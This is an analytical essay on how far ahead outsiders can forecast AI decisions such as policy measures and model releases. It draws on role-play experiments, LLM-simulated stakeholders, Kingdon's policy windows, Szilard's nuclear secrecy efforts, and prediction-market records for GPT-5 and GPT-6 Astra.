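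The evidence is also weak for unusual decisions. The essay reports both systems' forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The essay argues that both forecasts are doubtful because such a treaty is unlike the questions on which these systems have proved themselves, and because AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. This argument is reasonable, but the essay's author also admits to belonging to a movement that has put its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

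### Role-play of the parties

When a decision comes out of a conflict between a few parties, a forecaster can have people role-play the conflict. Each participant plays one side and reads about their role before reading about the situation. The participants then negotiate, and their decision is the forecast.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, used role-playing before a market reform in 1999. Its executives played the managers of rival generators, but ignored the results because the behaviour differed so much from what they expected of their rivals. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

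Green then tested the method on six real conflicts, disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Participants chose the most likely decision from a short list. He collected 207 forecasts from 290 people using unaided judgement, 99 from 21 experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), and 158 from role-plays involving 933 people. Averaged across the conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and role-play 64%.

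Other researchers suggested that game theorists might forecast some conflicts better than others. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict, and combined them with the five earlier ones in which the parties interacted. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

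| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Alltel's bid for the telephone company CenturyTel | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| An investment decision inside British Steel | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
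| An employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play by students beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by luck about 0.4% of the time if the methods were equally good. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on a forecast were no more accurate than the others. For the three business decisions (the supermarket plan, the takeover bid and the steel investment), average accuracy was 58% for role-play, 26% for unaided judgement and 15% for the game theorists. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners guessed how accurate the methods would be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

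Acting out the conflict seems to matter more than seeing the other side's point of view. In *Role Thinking*, Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduates only to imagine themselves in each party's position. Their 101 forecasts, covering nine conflicts, were little better than guessing. Green and Armstrong had more success with structured analogies, in which experts list similar past conflicts and forecast from how those ended. These forecasts were right 45% of the time, more often than unaided judgement but much less often than role-play.

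In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong judged that the 2002 experiment's design favoured game theory and that role-play's true advantage was therefore probably larger. His review of role-play research reports that across five real situations, role-play was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided expert opinion in 16% of 172. However, Armstrong was Green's collaborator, and three of the conflicts Green used came from Armstrong's earlier research, so this support is not fully independent.

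The experiments were also easier than forecasting a live AI decision, because the researchers knew the outcome when they wrote the list of options and could be sure the list included it. Someone forecasting a live decision has to write the list without knowing the outcome, and has to identify the parties. Role-play might help predict how a dispute between a board and a chief executive will end, but it is less suited to predicting which week a company will release a model, because there may be no opposing party to play and Green's method doesn't forecast dates.

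### Simulated stakeholders

Language models, rather than people, can play the parties to a decision. In an appendix, Le and colleagues describe an early version of the system behind GPS-Bench that did this for AI policy. Each agent received a role, such as politician, voter or AI company, and a set of incentives. It then stated how strongly it supported or opposed a measure and how important the issue was to its role. A government agent weighted these positions by electoral power and estimated the probability that the measure would be adopted.

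Le and colleagues ran the system on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described in neutral terms. It got 37 right (77%), with a Brier score of 0.11. Accuracy was 95% where the incentives were clear and 66% in the harder cases. The system gave a 35% chance to a bill in an "AI-hub state" that would have required safety tests and liability for frontier models, and the bill failed. It gave the same chance to the first broad state law against AI discrimination, which passed. The misses were mostly surprising decisions like this one, along with non-binding international declarations. Outsiders would have benefited most from a warning about the surprising decisions.

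The grading makes these figures look better than they are. Le and colleagues coded partly adopted and pending measures as 0.5, and counted any forecast between 25% and 75% as correct for them. For example, a 55% forecast on a pending measure counted as correct and got a Brier score of 0.0025. On a yes-or-no question, a 55% forecast scores about 0.20 at best. Six of the 28 cases listed in the paper were partial or pending. Under this rule, answering 50% to all 28 would score about 0.20 instead of the usual 0.25, so 0.11 is still a real improvement over guessing, but a smaller one than it seems.

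A bigger concern is that models may be recalling outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them. Removing the names may not prevent this, since there were few bills like the one in the "AI-hub state". Le and colleagues asked several models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. GPS-Bench's main predictor, a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data supposedly predates all six, still got four right, which weakens the newer results too.

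To test whether the agents were reasoning or recalling past outcomes, Le and colleagues invented eight measures in fictional places, and the system gave the expected answer every time. They also reversed the decisive incentive in five real cases, and all five predictions reversed too. For instance, the forecast for a vetoed bill to license frontier models rose to 82% when the description placed the bill a week after a catastrophic AI attack. These tests show that the agents respond to incentives, but memory may still have played a part in the 48 real cases, and the researchers themselves chose the right answers for the invented measures.

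A clean test would use only bills introduced after a model's training data ended, but such bills rarely have usable outcomes yet. Legislatures can pass a bill at any time, while most failures become official only when the session ends. Of 87 bills introduced after the end of January 2025, only 19 had both an outcome and verified background events, and only one of those had failed.

Le and colleagues say that newer work has superseded the 48-decision backtest, and they no longer present it as a current claim. In a related exercise, a version that updated public opinion and other conditions each year matched 15 of 17 real decisions from 2022 to 2025. They describe that version as suitable for scenario analysis, not prediction.

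The simulated agents also seem to lack what made human role-play work. When ten of them argued over the 2022 chip export controls, they tried 270 times to persuade each other, and no agent changed its position. Across a larger set of measures, a single model that considered all the parties together was better at predicting who would gain or lose than separate agents were, whether or not the agents could talk to each other. Predicting what each party would do was harder still. Le and colleagues asked models to pick each party's public responses to a measure from 15 types, such as lobbying, suing or complying. The best model scored 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and answering "comply" every time scored 0.12.

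Scenario analysis requires less of such a system because it compares the system's answers under different conditions. In one set of runs, the system gave a licence requirement for training frontier models an 8% chance in normal times and an 82% chance after a hypothetical attack on the electricity grid. The estimate for a lighter rule, requiring companies to report large training runs, rose from 18% to 82%. These estimates have not been tested against real events, and Le and colleagues treat only their direction and ordering as meaningful. An outside group could still use the results to decide which proposals to draft before an accident happens.

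## How advance notice affects outside influence

An outside group that wants to change a decision has to find out about it while the decision-maker can still change course, and then its effort has to make a difference. A simple model multiplies these conditions:

$$I = L \times O \times \Delta$$

$L$ is the chance that the group learns of the decision early enough to act. $O$ is the chance that the decision is still open when the group acts, and $\Delta$ is how much the group's effort would raise the probability of the outcome it wants if the decision is still open. Their product, $I$, is the group's expected influence in percentage points.

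Suppose two groups want Arden, the invented company from earlier sections, to delay a release until outside testers have finished. One is a campaign that needs eight weeks to hire people, write a demand and find allies. The other has standing capacity (staff, drafts and contacts it keeps ready) and needs only one week.

| | Campaign | Standing team |
|---|---|---|
| Notice needed | 8 weeks | 1 week |
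| Chance of learning in time | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance the decision is still open | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shift if it is open | 10 points | 10 points |
| Expected influence | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |

The team's advantage over the campaign is small and easy to reverse. If only 30% of such decisions were still open in the last week, the team would gain 2.1 points, less than the campaign would. The team also costs money in years when Arden decides nothing.

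However, the team can expect more than 2.8 points if it doesn't always wait until the last week to act. In the 30% of cases where the news comes eight weeks ahead, it can start at once, when the decision is 80% likely to be open. If it hears a week ahead in another 40% of cases, its expected influence is $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 10$, or 4 points. That is 1.6 points more than the campaign's, all from decisions the campaign would have heard about too late.

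All these numbers are invented. In real cases, the shift is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe what the decision-maker would have done without the effort.

### Predictable decisions that outsiders can't change

A week before a launch, Arden may have briefed journalists and promised customers a date. Evidence of these commitments would push a prediction market towards 95%, but the commitments also make the release hard to stop. Someone who learned of GPT-5's timing from the Polymarket price would have had at most four days' notice. They could have made a profitable bet, but probably couldn't have changed OpenAI's plans.

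Forecasters can also be confident before anyone has decided anything. Because only 2.5% of AI bills in Congress pass, a forecaster can be fairly sure that a new one will fail, even if no legislator has read it yet. The bill's supporters have plenty of time but little chance of success. If their effort multiplied the odds of passage by 1.5, it would raise a 50% chance to 60%, but a 2.5% chance to only 3.7%.

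To decide whether to act, a group therefore needs to compare two forecasts, one for what will happen if it acts and one for what will happen if it doesn't. The published probability can't replace this comparison, because published forecasts usually blend the two by allowing for whatever lobbying the forecasters expect.

Even with enough notice, a group that is uncertain about a decision's content may prepare the wrong request. Suppose the group correctly expects a release decision in September and prepares a demand that Arden offer only a smaller version of the model. But Arden plans to give the full model to forty chosen customers, and the only open question is when everyone else will get it. If a standing team guesses the right question half the time, its expected influence falls from 2.8 points to 1.4. The team can draft requests for several outcomes, but that costs more.

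### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a similar conflict between knowing enough and acting early enough. Early in a technology's development, people can control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies, workers and customers by then depend on the technology and will defend it.

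Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, but the same problem can occur within a single decision. Critics can't say what is wrong with Arden's model until the company finishes its safety tests, and by the time the results are out, the launch may be only days away.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that people can correct later, and designing them so that mistakes do less damage. For example, a system built from many small units is easier to change than one built from a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work, and that they neglect the question of who holds decision-makers to account. They also note that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes.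 An outside group can use that knowledge without knowing anything about Arden's plans.

The main objection is that societies have often managed to control new technologies anyway. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real but argues that experience refutes its extreme form. For example, a new factory process may emit familiar pollutants, so regulators can understand the danger without understanding the process. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, yet the article counts it as a success overall, despite Chernobyl. Operators couldn't calculate every path to an accident, but they could build in several layers of protection.

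The article also notes that advocates of regulation often lose the first round or two and win later, as the activity grows and its harms become harder to dismiss. That should encourage outsiders who miss one decision, but the article adds that this strategy depends on the damage being gradual and reversible. It describes control as hardest when the cause of harm is newly identified, the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions.

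Early decisions may also be less open to influence than they look. In research on fisheries, Ludwig and colleagues argued that when nobody knows how large a catch is sustainable, political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates. An outside group that points to uncertainty about AI may likewise face opposition from people who profit from optimistic assumptions.

### Kingdon's policy windows

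John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers a way to cope with short notice. The political scientist described three separate streams in government. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem, perhaps because of a major event or public complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The political stream includes elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when the three streams come together.

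Policy windows can close quickly, and most close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* lists several reasons from Kingdon's account for why they close, such as a crisis ending, a key person leaving or no single proposal winning out. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often moves to another problem before officials have had time to consider options from scratch. Advocates may therefore need to have a solution ready before the problem gets attention.

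Outside groups need less notice of a decision if they prepare their proposals in advance. Kingdon wrote that successful advocates, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) cites a policy analyst in Kingdon's book who compares advocates to surfers, who have to be ready to paddle when the big wave comes. A prepared group doesn't have to know when the window will open, but it still has to guess roughly what kind of proposal officials will want.

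How long a group has to stay prepared depends on whether the window is scheduled. It can hire staff a few months before a budget, but to use a window that opens after a court ruling or a disaster, it has to pay them all the time. If a relevant decision comes up once every five years, the group pays five years of salaries for one chance, which was worth 2.8 points in the earlier example. A team that covers several companies and agencies would get more chances for its money.

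One criticism is that Kingdon's account may be more of a metaphor than a theory. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that confusing the two can hold back testable theories. A historian can explain any reform's success or failure afterwards by saying whether the streams came together. To forecast with this idea, someone would have to say how to recognise an open window before the result is known.

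Accounts of successful advocates may also make windows look easier to use than they are, because a group that spends ten years preparing for a window that never opens is unlikely to become a case study. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, an article about the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, argues that windows vary in size and that illustrations of success understate the difficulty.

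### Secrecy and public notice

A decision-maker who expects opposition can keep the decision secret until it is too late to stop, for example by announcing it only after contracts are signed. So decision-makers often have the most reason to hide the decisions that outsiders most want to fight. This fits the geopolitical markets described earlier, where traders anticipated talks much better than military strikes. A good forecasting record on uncontroversial product launches may therefore be poor evidence of how much warning outsiders will get of a decision they want to stop.

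Secrecy also has drawbacks for the decision-maker. A board that consults nobody loses the chance to hear about mistakes or win allies. If employees, investors or courts can still undo the decision, being surprised may make them more determined to do so.

Notice-and-comment rules require agencies to disclose planned decisions before they are final. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a United States federal agency generally has to publish a proposal before making a binding rule, accept written public comments, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Agencies often allow 30 to 60 days for comments. Anyone who follows the official announcements will learn of the proposal in time to respond to its text, which greatly reduces the risk of preparing the wrong request.

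Public notice doesn't guarantee that a decision is still open. An agency may have spent years on a proposal and be reluctant to change more than the details. Comment periods also favour organisations that already have lawyers and technical staff. Some rules arrive with no warning because the act has exceptions, including for military and foreign affairs and for cases where an agency has good cause to skip the process. Companies generally have no comparable duty to consult the public before they release a model.

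### Forecasts that change the decision

A public forecast can also change the decision it predicts. Suppose forecasters announce an 85% chance that Arden will release its model in September. Critics see the forecast and organise, and Arden postpones the release. The forecasters get a very poor Brier score of 0.72, although 85% may have been a fair estimate at the time and their warning may have caused the delay. A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. If opponents of a bill read that it is certain to pass, some may stop fighting it and bargain over amendments instead.

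A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction. Say that critics work harder the more likely a release looks, so that publishing a probability $p$ changes the true probability to

$$f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$$

Suppose a decision has a 90% chance of going ahead if no forecast is published, and critics' response to a published forecast lowers that chance by half the published figure. If the forecaster publishes 90%, the true chance falls to 45%. A forecast of 60% would be accurate, because $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. Traders in a prediction market could in principle settle on 60% if they understood how the critics would respond.

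If critics react only when a forecast passes some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose they organise only if the published chance of a release is above 50%, and the release is 80% likely if they do nothing and 30% likely if they organise. A forecast of 50% or less leaves the true chance at 80%, and a higher forecast lowers it to 30%, so every published forecast is wrong.

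It is hard to judge forecasters who are trying to help outsiders, because a false alarm and a successful warning can look identical afterwards. Forecasters can partly solve this by recording in advance how likely the decision is if nobody intervenes and how likely it is given the planned effort, though only one of these forecasts will be tested.

### What Leó Szilárd's foresight achieved

The physicist Leó Szilárd is a popular example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and acted on it. Katja Grace examined his story in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. According to this summary, Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands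 of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany.

Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, drawing on Grace's report, recounts that the British War Office refused his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. Historians disagree about what he wanted from the patent. Grace found it unclear whether he meant to hide the technology or to interest the military, and concluded that the patent did neither.

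Szilárd's prediction was also less complete than it now seems. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd didn't know what nuclear process would sustain the reaction, because nobody had discovered fission yet. Szilárd planned to fire neutrons at many materials, starting with iridium, which is 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. If the British government had acted on his general forecast, it might have funded the wrong experiments. Wellerstein thinks that other physicists had good reason to doubt Szilárd in 1934, and that the patent looks visionary today only if people ignore its errors.

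Szilárd understood the problem 45 years before Collingridge described it. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he feared that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". In terms of the model, he had years of notice and the decisions were far from settled, but he had little influence over them because leading physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable.

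Fission changed that. When Szilárd heard of its discovery in January 1939, he quickly saw that it might be the reaction he had been looking for, and he tried to stop physicists from publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. Weart's account of what followed shows how he lost the most important case:

- On February 2, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger. He said that he might send a cable later if American physicists agreed on a plan.
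- No cable came for weeks. Joliot's team assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.
- On March 31, Szilárd and his allies proposed a detailed plan. Journals would receive papers and record who was first, but would delay printing them. Leading British physicists supported it.
- Joliot's team replied around April 5 that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They wrongly believed that an American press report had already revealed the key result.
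- On April 7, they sent off an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and *Nature* published it on April 22.

The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Szilárd had thought about the problem for five years, yet his detailed proposal for secrecy reached Paris about a week too late. Joliot also opposed secrecy in principle, feared losing credit and funding to rivals, and doubted that everyone would keep to the plan. Weart adds that the French might have found the proposal more plausible if Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

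Szilárd had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner to delay one that pointed the way to plutonium. After Szilárd pressed for secrecy, the head of the Columbia University group asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace concludes more cautiously that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

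Leo Szilard's most famous action seems to have mattered least. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt by letter to the possibility of nuclear weapons, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium. Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein attributes the acceleration to a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb. The committee's chair didn't share the report, so a British visitor bypassed him and convinced Vannevar Bush, the official who then took over fission research. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when or whether the United States built the bomb, though he calls this speculative.

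Szilárd's foresight gave him much less influence than the popular story claims. Its main benefit was that when fission was discovered, he already understood what it might mean and had a plan for secrecy. One case can't show how often foresight works, and better evidence is scarce. AI Impacts looked for other cases of early action against unfamiliar risks and listed four, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three are Szilárd's own efforts, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells.

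### Influence without prediction

Secrecy became reliable only when physicists stopped negotiating over individual papers. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send every paper on fission to his committee before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject. Because the rule covered every paper, the committee didn't need to predict who would discover what.

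Outsiders can work on standing rules instead of trying to improve their forecasts. A law requiring outside tests before every release would apply to Arden's model even if nobody outside the company knew it existed. State attorneys general, for example, were able to use their existing powers over charities when OpenAI set out to change its corporate structure. Companies' published safety rules can serve a similar purpose if the companies follow them.

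Outsiders can also try to affect who makes the decisions. Wellerstein calls Bush probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only he had both the power and the will to turn a small research effort into a bomb programme. A group that helps choose a regulator or board member may influence decisions that nobody has thought of yet. It still has to predict how that person will behave, which is uncertain but may be easier than predicting a release date.

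Trying to change a rule isn't necessarily a better use of resources. Suppose a new rule would shift each of ten later decisions by 2 points, but a campaign for it has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is 2 points, less than the 2.8 points the standing team expected from a single decision. If the chance of success is 20%, the expected gain is 4 points. The rule's writers also have to anticipate what kinds of decision it should cover, and a company can rewrite rules it imposed on itself.

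Adopting a rule is itself a decision, so timing still matters. Breit made his proposal as German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, one of the leading physicists who agreed to it, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

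## Release dates of GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI was free to choose both dates, since no law or calendar set them. Forecasters published predictions for each release well in advance, so we can check how early outsiders knew the date and how much they knew about the model.

### Forecasts for GPT-5

In late 2023, a forecaster could base a prediction for GPT-5 on three gaps between numbered GPT models. GPT-2 came 8 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. Each gap was roughly twice the one before, and continuing the pattern put GPT-5 in late 2028. Users of forecasting sites expected it far sooner. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the price implied a 62% chance that GPT-5 would come before 2025, and the Metaculus community's median estimate was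 September 2024.

GPT-5 took 29 months. Assuming that the 34-month gap would repeat would have given a release date at the end of 2025, which was closer than the crowd's forecast.

Metaculus forecasts from four moments show how the crowd's view changed. The two earliest come from versions of Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023) in which forecasters predicted the date assuming a particular outcome on another question. The two latest come from the main question, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023). Each range covers the middle half of the probability.

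| Forecast | Middle estimate | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2023 | August 25, 2024 | May 18, 2024 to February 10, 2025 | 347 days too early |
| January 1, 2024 | January 22, 2025 | June 15, 2024 to August 30, 2025 | 197 days too early |
| Winter 2024–25 | July 5, 2025 | May 1 to September 30, 2025 | 33 days too early |
| Last before release | August 14, 2025 | July 30 to September 12, 2025 | 7 days too late |

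The top two forecasts closed a day apart, but their middle estimates differ by five months. One assumed that a deepfake attempt would be reported in major news, and the other assumed that a law limiting language models would be introduced. Such a law might delay a model, but the difference may have more to do with who answered each question.

The crowd did much better by the winter, when Metaculus had 996 forecasters on the question. Some of that improvement came just from waiting, because every month without a release ruled out more early dates. By late November 2024, the chance of a release before 2025 had fallen to 7% on Manifold. Averaged over the whole time the question was open, the crowd's baseline score on Metaculus was 7.0, only slightly better than the 0 it would have earned by spreading probability evenly over the permitted dates.

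Industry gossip was no more accurate. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks claims made on the *All-In* podcast, records a speaker saying in April 2024 that GPT-5 would supposedly come out "any day, week or month", but it came out 15 months later.

The exact date became clear only shortly before the launch. In mid-July 2025, Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) stood at 19%, and July passed without a release. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reports that in the days before the launch, Polymarket traders gave a 75% chance of a release by August 10. It attributes the rise to a podcast appearance and X posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and to press leaks. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* shows about $2 million of trading on the contract for that day alone.

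### Forecasts for GPT-6

The Metaculus user exmateriae (2025) posted *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* fifteen days after GPT-5 came out. By autumn, 16 people had answered, and their median estimate was March 9, 2027. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) lists the range for GPT-6 as September 26, 2026 to December 15, 2027. GPT-6's rollout began 187 days before the median estimate and 23 days before the start of the range. Forecasters had expected GPT-5 earlier than it came out, and some may have overcorrected for GPT-6.

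Bettors made the opposite mistake. *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) reported that in December 2025 they gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026. It didn't, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.24, about what a 50% forecast would get. The Metaculus forecasters had given only a 25% chance of a launch before September 26, 2026, about three months after the bettors' deadline. GPT-6 launched between the two deadlines.

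Expectations of a June release faded gradually. In March 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of a model called GPT-6 arriving before June 1 at 14%. By mid-May, the Polymarket price for a release by the end of June was 11%, according to *GPT-6 released by…?* on BetaPoly, a site that displays Polymarket data. Even the September 30 contract fell 20.5 points to 57% in the week to April 25, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and some traders had presumably hoped that this model would be called GPT-6.

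On August 1, OpenAI disclosed that its next major model was Astra but did not confirm that it would be called GPT-6. Polymarket then had separate contracts for "Astra" and "GPT-6". The table combines Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), as of August 14, with the prices that Sun Media's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) reported on August 19. The GPT-6 prices, also from August, come from Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* and *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*.

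| Deadline in 2026 | Astra, August 14 | Astra, reported August 19 | GPT-6, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31 | 13% | – | 11% |
| September 15 | 40% | 59% | 21% |
| September 30 | 78% | 72% | 43% |

Dividing the GPT-6 price by the August 14 Astra price gives 0.53 for September 15 and 0.55 for September 30. Traders apparently thought that an Astra release by either date had a roughly even chance of counting as GPT-6, so much of the apparent doubt about the release date was about the model's name. Sun Media describes the 72% as a slight fall from 78% for GPT-6 in July. This seems to mix up the two contracts, since the price for GPT-6 itself had fallen to about 43%.

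Traders also changed their minds about which half of September was more likely. On August 14 they gave a 38% chance to a release between September 16 and 30. Five days later they gave that period 13%, and the chance of a release before September 16 had risen by 19 points. Only $13,473 had been traded on the September 15 contract by August 14, so a few people could have moved the price that far.

The August 31 contract's deadline passed without a release. The settlement of the September contracts depends on what counts as a "release". *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's September 3 announcement, which gave Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Polymarket's rules excluded closed betas and private access, so the September 3 rollout wasn't enough by itself. If OpenAI kept its promise to subscribers, both September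 deadlines were met, and the forecasts reported on August 19 get good Brier scores of 0.17 and 0.08.

### A forecast from release intervals

OpenAI's main models after GPT-5 were GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and 6 Astra. The gaps between releases, starting from GPT-5, were 126, 84, 49, 77 and 56 days. On August 19, 2026, a forecaster would have known the first four gaps and that 41 days had passed since GPT-5.6.

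All four known gaps were longer than 41 days, so all are relevant. September 15 was day 68, and only the 49-day gap had ended by then, which gives a 25% chance of a release by that date. September 30 was day 83, and the 77-day gap had also ended by then, which raises the chance to 50%. The 84-day gap would have ended one day later. With so few cases, a single day can move the forecast by 25 percentage points.

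The answer also depends on which releases count. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and a coding model on February 5, 2026. Including them splits two of the long gaps into four shorter ones. Counting only models with whole-number names, such as GPT-5, gives a very different answer.

| Releases counted | Known gaps | By September 15 | By September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 8, 15, 34 and 29 months | 0% | 0% |
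| Main models since GPT-5 | 126, 84, 49 and 77 days | 25% | 50% |
| The same, plus GPT-5.1 and the coding model | 97, 29, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days | 50% | 75% |
| Polymarket traders, for comparison | – | 59% | 72% |

The longest list of releases gives the prediction closest to the traders'. The six gaps on that list average exactly 56 days, which puts the next release on September 3. The closeness is mostly luck, since the individual gaps range from 28 to 97 days. A forecaster would also have needed a reason to choose this list in advance. A reasonable one is that the contract asked about OpenAI's next major model, and OpenAI had been releasing models often, whatever it called them. The objection is that a minor update or a coding model isn't a major model.

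Gaps between releases also can't account for events that change a company's plans. OpenAI moved GPT-5.2 up from late December because of competition, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*. The competition was probably from Google, since Kubinec notes that Gemini 3 led Altman to declare a "code red". A worrying test result can instead delay a release. On August 7, OpenAI said it had slowed Astra's release over cyber risks.

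The day of the week was easier to predict. OpenAI released all six models on a Thursday, so all five gaps are whole numbers of weeks. This is only a habit, since GPT-5.1 came out on a Wednesday, but a forecaster who knew the week could make a good guess at the day.

### What outsiders knew about the models

Part of GPT-5's design was public before its launch. Digital Money Box reported that the model would decide for each request whether to answer quickly or reason for longer, and expected a "minor evolution". According to the April 2024 podcast rumour, GPT-5 would be a big improvement over GPT-4, so people who agreed that it was coming still disagreed about how much it would matter.

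OpenAI introduced Astra through ten results in mathematics a month before the rollout, without giving a release date, so outsiders learned about its capability first. Polymarket offered contracts on the model's test scores, but hardly anyone traded them. On August 14, the price of one contract implied a 24% chance that Astra would debut at 60% or higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut with a Humanity’s Last Exam score* shows that trading in that contract totaled $61 and that the best offers to buy and sell were 35 cents apart. That is too little trading to treat 24% as a crowd forecast.

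Traders also forecast Astra's score on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut on the Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives a 70% chance of at least 1490, and Orrery's companion page gives a 44% chance of at least 1500. Together, these imply a 26% chance of a score of at least 1490 but below 1500. These figures may be less precise than they look, because the 1500 contract had only about $600 available to trade against.

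OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to Astra and $50 per million tokens it generated. Willison points out that Anthropic charged the same for its rival models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. A forecaster who assumed that OpenAI would match its closest competitor's price would have been right, though that assumption is easier to choose in hindsight.

Outsiders had better warning of the access limits, because OpenAI announced some of them before the launch. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the launch confirmed earlier plans to restrict Astra's hacking abilities, which OpenAI had placed in its highest risk category. The public version would refuse to write working attacks on software flaws. Vetted security specialists would get fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI announced no access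 for free users. A company worried about new attackers could therefore plan around the restrictions before it knew the launch day.

### Evidence of insider trading

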